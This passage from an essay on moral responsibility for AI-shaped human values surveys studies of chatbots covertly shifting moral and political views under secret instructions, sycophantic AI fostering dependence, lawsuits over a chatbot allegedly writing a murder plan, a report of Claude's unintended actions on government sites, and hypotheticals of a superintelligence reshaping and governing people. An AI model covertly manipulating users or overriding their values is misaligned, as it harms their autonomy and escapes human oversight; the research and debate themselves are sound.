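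### What developers say about their part

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic writes that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The company's research page, *Alignment*, describes work on the "ideal persona" for Claude. So Anthropic openly claims to shape Claude. The Westminster divines also qualified their claim about shaping, but in a different way. They held that nothing escapes God's decree, whereas Anthropic says that some of Claude's behaviour may not match its plan.

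A company could admit causal responsibility for shaping an agent while denying blame for a particular act. Anthropic calls Claude's actions on those websites "unintended", which answers a charge of intent but not one of negligence. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and published an account, adding that the cases had minimal real-world effects. Dog owners do much the same when they apologise to a neighbour and mend the fence. They accept that they must answer for the dog, whether or not they think they did anything wrong.

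### Does blaming the AI let people off?

Matthias feared that there would be nobody to blame, whereas Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, worry that talk of responsible machines could hide people who are to blame. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility gets lost. Suppose an office wrongly refuses a woman's disability benefit. The official says the system made the decision, and the supplier says the office chose to use the system. Schmitz and Bryson argue that such sinks come from decisions about how to build the system and run the office, and are not an inevitable result of using AI. Whoever made those decisions can therefore be at fault for the sink itself. They recommend clear lines of human accountability and ways for staff to check that the system is working properly.

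They also point out that the law relies on penalties, which affect people because people can suffer and want to keep their jobs and freedom. Courtenage answers a similar objection by noting that we punish companies, which don't suffer either. But a fine changes what a company does because the people who run it care about money. Punishing an AI system would need a comparable way to change how the system or its developer behaves.

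If the zero-sum view is false, an AI system could be responsible for a harm without making its developer less responsible. People might still treat the AI as an excuse for the developer. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, warn that blame could shift away from developers if people come to see an AI as a moral agent to the same degree as a corporation. They showed 975 Americans a selection from 26 entities and asked how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest of the 14 AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation or an adult human.

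Ladak and colleagues didn't ask about the makers. Most of the earlier experiments they summarise put a machine in a human's place. In one by Stuart and Kneer, a person, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. People blamed the robot, but less than they blamed the person or the corporation for the same decision. This shows that people will blame machines, but not that they then blame the makers less. In the experiment about hacked bank accounts, people did judge an AI alongside its user, and they blamed the AI more.

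Researchers could test whether blaming an AI protects its developer from blame by varying how responsible the AI seems, keeping the developer's conduct the same, and asking about each separately. They could model the study on Phillips and Shaw's story of the two villages, in which blame for the workers changed but blame for the government hardly did. If people judge AI in the same way, they could blame a system for what it did and still blame its developer.

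## Who would own the deeds of people whose values a superintelligence had shaped?

Developers shape AI systems, and those systems may in turn shape the people who talk to them. If a chatbot changes what a woman values and she then commits a crime, both the chatbot and the company that trained it have helped shape her. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could shape people's actions much more precisely. It might approach the power of Mele's goddess Diana, who knew thirty years ahead what a person with a given character would do. Today's chatbots influence people more crudely, but researchers have begun to measure how far chatbots can shift people's moral views.

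### Moral judgements after a conversation

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on the language model GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against harming the innocent, and the other from consequences. 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots before judging them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. In only half of the dilemmas would a harmful act bring about a greater good. The researchers compared answers between the two sets of dilemmas to score concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately.

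Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other about the same. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their concern for rules and by 0.98 in their concern for outcomes, which are large differences in this kind of research. Much of the change lasted, with gaps of 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later, although people were judging dilemmas they had already discussed and may have remembered the arguments.

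A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change spread to other subjects. The chatbots discussed only the dilemmas, and participants then rated 11 new policies. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot cared more about rules, and this was associated with less support for policies as different as abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues suggest that such people see voting for a change as an act that might be wrong, so keeping things as they are feels safer. The other chatbot had no comparable effect. These estimates cover only the influence through people's moral leanings, so they don't measure how many votes a chatbot would change overall.

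In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants, mostly of student age, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. A chatbot with secret instructions then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for severity if it was below. Harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had given mild ratings, those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about other things, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

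This result calls for caution, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out drift as the explanation. But the ratings they used for comparison averaged about 5.4 at the start, so they had little room to drift. The chatbot also had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

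An AI can change what people do without changing what they value. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 people, in which AI models talked to British adults for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed the most opinions didn't produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. These people mostly acted on convictions they already had, so it would be strange to say their signatures belonged to the AI.

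### Influence in ordinary use

All these researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month, they secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

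Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. Four in ten of the targeted users never encountered the subject, but that doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimated effect on those the arguments reached was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were brief remarks in conversations about something else. Even so, the targeted users were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

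This is the best evidence so far that a company would struggle to steer its users secretly. It is less reassuring about moral influence, because people often talk to a chatbot about their quarrels and love affairs but rarely about basic income. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that might lead users to false beliefs, to judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risks were greater when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

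### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
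- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, providers should build safeguards against such harm into a chatbot before releasing it.

The reasoning behind the ban resembles the bypassing view of manipulation. According to the guidelines, subliminal techniques "bypass a person's rational defences", and manipulation can reduce people to tools for somebody else's ends. Unlike Turner's principle, though, the law doesn't require a plan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators extended the ban to harmful distortion that is an "effect" of a system rather than its objective.

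The fourth condition is significant harm, which the European Commission's *Recital 29*, in explaining the ban, describes as damage to people's health or financial interests. An AI that secretly made a whole city more generous without damaging anyone's health or finances seems not to meet this condition. The ban exists to protect autonomy, but it seems to apply only when the manipulation also does some other damage. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might count the loss of autonomy as psychological harm.

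Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, criticises the law for a different reason. He thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over months of conversation, when no single exchange looks important. One of his examples is a British man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth. A chatbot assured him that he wasn't mad, that he would succeed, and that they would be together forever. Krook adds that telling users they are talking to an AI may not help, since there is evidence that such labels can deepen their trust.

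The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of enforcement arose from incidents at AI laboratories.

### Lawsuits over what users did

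Plaintiffs in North America are trying to hold chatbot makers liable for what users did to themselves or to others. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 such lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty came from survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. They accuse the company of giving the killer "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to warn the police. Months before the attack, OpenAI had considered reporting the killer's violent conversations. It closed her account instead, and she opened another.

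In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists the claims, which include product liability, manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

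James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in November 2026. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusing her and would leave her with nothing, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, the Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports. The suit was only about a month old at the start of December 2026, and all these complaints contain allegations that courts may not accept.

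The complaints contain three kinds of accusation, which need different tests. Fuelling a delusion is a kind of shaping, writing a murder plan is assistance, and keeping quiet about a threat is permission. Someone who helps with a murder can share the blame without having influenced the murderer's values, so the claim about the plan could succeed even if the claim about the delusions failed.

The Hindustan Times headline *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) implicates OpenAI without excusing Gates's wife. If the zero-sum view is false, proof of OpenAI's guilt would not reduce hers. But the claim about delusions might help her, because a person who acts on a delusion may have an excuse whatever caused the delusion. Evidence that strengthened one part of Gates's case against OpenAI might therefore weaken the criminal case against his wife.

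### Three ways to change what someone values

A person's values might change as a side effect of using an AI, because an AI gave her a sound argument, or because a superintelligence deliberately gave her the dispositions of a good person. Nobody has run an experiment on a superintelligence, so the verdicts below are inferences from principles that philosophers worked out for people such as Ernie, whom Diana designed, and Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight.

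| | Side effect of use | Sound argument | Deliberate reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the shaper foresee the deed? | Not this deed, though developers could foresee that some users would change | Possibly, if it knew the person well | Probably |
| Did it intend the deed? | No | It intended a belief, and perhaps the deed | It intended the good deeds but not the crimes |
| Did it control the alternatives? | Very little | No, unless it could predict her response to every argument | Almost entirely |
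| Did it bypass her judgement? | Partly | No | Yes, if it replaced values she already had |
| Did she consent? | To using the AI, but not to changing | To the discussion | Only if she asked for the change beforehand |

In the last column, consent has to come before the change because a superintelligence could also make people glad that it had changed them. Their approval afterwards would then be a result of its influence, and poor evidence that they would have agreed beforehand.

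### A grudge that nobody planned

Suppose Marta spends her evenings telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot always takes Marta's side. After a year she has become more vindictive, and one night she breaks her sister's windows.

Experiments make the first part of this story plausible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to repair it, possibly because the AI seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Those whose model adapted to them came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information, though nobody had tried to persuade them of anything.

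On most views philosophers have defended, Marta is responsible for the broken windows. Her judgement worked throughout, and on any evening she could have asked herself how her sister saw things. The change in her was also slow, unlike Sally's, and people have always acquired grudges from friends who flatter them. She would have a better excuse if the chatbot had damaged her ability to think about the quarrel, as Gates alleges happened to his wife.

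The chatbot didn't plan the damage, but it may still have been manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, prefers to define manipulation in terms of indifference, rather than accept the popular idea that it is always hidden influence. Roughly, on his definition, a manipulator wants to have an effect and doesn't care whether he gives the other person good reasons. A chatbot whose training rewarded it for pleasing people could fit that description without hiding anything. Whether we can also blame it depends on whether it has the abilities of a responsible agent.

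Its developers are in a worse position. They couldn't foresee Marta's act, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can be fairly sure that flattery will make some of them behave worse. ChatGPT alone has an estimated 900 million weekly users, according to Teng and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs or judgements. A developer that knows this and still trains its models on users' ratings without correcting for it is to blame for negligence, even if it intended no particular harm.

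The same kind of drift could make people better. If a patient chatbot gradually made Marta more patient and she forgave her sister, Marta would deserve praise for forgiving her. The developers would deserve little praise unless they had hoped to make their users more patient.

### A sound argument and a burned barn

Now suppose an AI shows Marta accurate evidence that a nearby farm treats its pigs cruelly. She checks the evidence, thinks about it for a week, and then burns down the farm's empty barn. The AI influenced her through her own judgement, so neither the bypassing view nor Frankfurt's hard line excuses her. If she had instead started a campaign to rescue the pigs, she would deserve praise for the same reason.

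The AI's share of the responsibility depends largely on what it wanted and expected. If it told Marta the truth because she asked, and had no reason to expect arson, it did nothing wrong. If it wanted the fire and chose its words to cause it, it resembles Blomberg's Stringer, who told Omar a painful truth so that Omar would kill for him. A superintelligence might be almost certain what Marta would do, so it could seldom claim, as a human can, that it had no idea how she would react.

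Near-certain prediction also raises a difficulty for the bypassing view. A superintelligence might have a thousand sound arguments available and know which one would lead Marta to the barn. Every sentence it said to her would be true, and she would assess each one with care, yet it would have as much control over the result as Diana had over Ernie. Turner would presumably excuse Marta because another agent deliberately arranged her decision, but a defender of the bypassing view could not. Philosophers usually treat honest argument as the model of respectful influence, but whether it is respectful seems to depend partly on the speaker not knowing what the listener will conclude.

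Current systems are a long way from that kind of control. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to use facts and evidence helped more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

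However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 factual claims per conversation when researchers told it to use facts, more than most people could check. An AI trained purely to persuade would therefore not be a good example of sound argument. If it misled Marta about the farm, she would have the ordinary excuse of someone who acted on a lie, though believing that pigs were suffering wouldn't fully excuse arson.

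### People made to choose well

In the last case, a superintelligence wants people to treat one another well, so it makes them compassionate and loyal. Because of this change, Marta gives a kidney to a stranger, and she also lies in court to keep a frightened friend out of prison. The superintelligence wanted the donation, and it foresaw the lie but accepted it as an unwanted side effect of making people loyal.

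If the superintelligence replaced Marta's values one night while she slept, then on the bypassing view she is not to blame for her lie and deserves no praise for giving the kidney, at least until she has had time to question her new values and has kept them. If it designed her from birth, she is like Ernie, and on the same view she is responsible for both acts. Frankfurt would hold her responsible in either case. Turner's principle has the uncomfortable result that she deserves no praise for the gift, which the superintelligence arranged, but is still to blame for the lie, which it only foresaw. A society that followed this principle would blame reshaped people for their crimes but not praise them for kindness that another agent had planned.

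The superintelligence is harder to excuse. Unlike the chatbot in Marta's first story, it would understand moral reasons at least as well as we do, so the usual grounds for denying that a machine is responsible would not apply. Courtenage could still argue that its own design excuses it. But by the same argument, its design of Marta would excuse her, and only the developers would be responsible for both acts. That would be hard to believe if they had never imagined that it would change anyone's character.

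The developers' responsibility depends on what they asked for and what they knew. If they told the system to make people compassionate, they are like the chairman in Gantman and colleagues' experiment, who chose the programme that the vice president carried out. They would share the blame for reshaping people without consent and might share some credit for the kidney. If they asked only for a helpful system and released it without finding out whether it would reshape people, they were reckless. A good outcome wouldn't change that, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely deserves no praise for it.

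On the hard line, Marta, the superintelligence and its developers could all be responsible for the lie, and none of them could reduce their blame by pointing to the other two. But Marta would answer for lying under oath, the superintelligence for giving her a character that it knew would lead to the lie, and the developers for releasing a system that could do this to people.

### Could the ruler also be the judge?

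Suppose the superintelligence also governs and puts Marta on trial for perjury. She might reply that it has no right to condemn her, since it made her the kind of person who would lie for a friend. This reply fails on McKenna's account, because a shaper loses its standing to condemn only if it intended the wrong. It may succeed on King's account, because the superintelligence knowingly put her on the path to the lie.

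Capes accepted that a parent may scold children who sulk at a family gathering, partly because the parent could not have made them behave well without interfering with their freedom. The superintelligence can't use this defence, because it had already interfered with Marta's character and could have made her honest as well as loyal. It therefore seems to have less right to condemn her than the parent has to scold the children, even though it didn't want her to lie.

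The superintelligence could still act to prevent further harm. Even without the standing to express indignation, it could detain a violent man to protect his neighbours, as a hospital can isolate a patient with a dangerous infection without blaming him for being ill. But it should give up punishment meant as condemnation, and it may owe something to the people it detains, since it helped to make them dangerous.

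Human judges, rather than the superintelligence, might condemn Marta, as George's wife could condemn him for slapping Jen. But if the superintelligence had shaped the judges' values too, it would also have produced their indignation. A system of justice under such a ruler might need some judges whose characters the ruler had not shaped. Those judges could at least ask whether the ruler's idea of a good character was right.

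### Fences in the moral zoo

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold asked whether AI would police human values. They point out that people are "far from reliably human-friendly", so for our own safety we should want powerful machines to be ethically better than we are. This leads to two problems. The first is how to tell machines what to aim for when we disagree about it ourselves. The second, which Price and Vold call the destination problem, is that we might lose our autonomy by letting such machines guide us.

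Price and Vold don't think every loss of this kind is bad. Nobody should regret losing the freedom to keep slaves or to send children to work in factories. They give the example of an AI that allocates health care more fairly than people do but leaves senior doctors with less discretion. They worry that we might come to live under "ethical overlords" in a "well-curated moral zoo", with fences so good that we never notice them.

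How much credit people can claim for acting well depends on whether an AI reshapes what they want or only fences off what they can do. Suppose a doctor wants to move her friend up a waiting list, but the AI won't let her. She deserves no praise for the fairness of the list. A colleague who never thinks of cheating can take full credit for being fair, because the AI never has to stop him. He is like Frankfurt's Frank, who made his own choice, so the waiting neuroscientist didn't have to step in. Fences would thus deprive only some people of credit, but it might become impossible to tell which people, since the two doctors' records would look the same.

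Reshaping would make the first doctor want to be fair. Her decisions would express her values, and her patients would have as much reason to be grateful. But she would no longer achieve anything by resisting temptation, and philosophers would disagree about whether she deserved praise, as they do about Ernie. She would have a stronger claim to praise if she had asked for help with her favouritism, like Beth with her honesty pill, than if a superintelligence had cured her of it without telling her.

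Sharma and colleagues take a stricter view. They think each person has to discover values for herself, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgements, "however well-intentioned, risks disempowering" her. In the extreme case, people would become mere "substrates" through which an AI lives. One could object that parents choose many of their children's values, and nobody concludes that a kind adult is just a vehicle for her mother. Sharma and colleagues accept that children may properly defer to their parents. The important difference may be that children usually grow up able to reject what their parents taught them. If so, people would have a much stronger claim to moral credit for their deeds if a superintelligence left them able to question the values it had shaped, even if most of them ended up agreeing with it.

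### If the AI leaves people alone

A superintelligence might decide that it has no right to change anyone's character. Some people would then commit murders that it could have prevented by making them gentler. The victims' families could ask it why it let the murders happen, as people have long asked God.

A superintelligence that could have made people gentler, but didn't, would have a better answer for the murders they commit than a God who determines everything, since it didn't cause them. It could say that it values people's independence, like a mother who lets her grown son live alone although she knows he will sometimes drink too much. This answer depends on the claim that making people gentler would have taken away their independence. The superintelligence would need a different reason if people could have become gentler and still been able to question their values, or if the murderers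 had asked for help and it had refused.

Respect for independence also wouldn't justify doing nothing. The AI could warn a victim, call the police or take away a gun without changing anybody's values. It could offer to change people who want to change, and argue honestly with those who don't. The survivors of Tumbler Ridge accuse OpenAI of assisting and encouraging the killer, but they also say that it should have warned the police about her, which it could have done without changing her character. An AI that refused to reshape people would have more reason to use these other means, because it would have given up the most effective one.

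A superintelligence that declined to redesign people would still influence everyone it talked to. Lyu and colleagues ask whether language models should promote certain moral principles or adapt to the views of each user. Even adapting would influence users, since a chatbot that shared all of Marta's opinions about her sister would make her more certain of them. A superintelligence could avoid influencing people only if it stopped talking to them, and it would probably know better than any human adviser what its influence would do.
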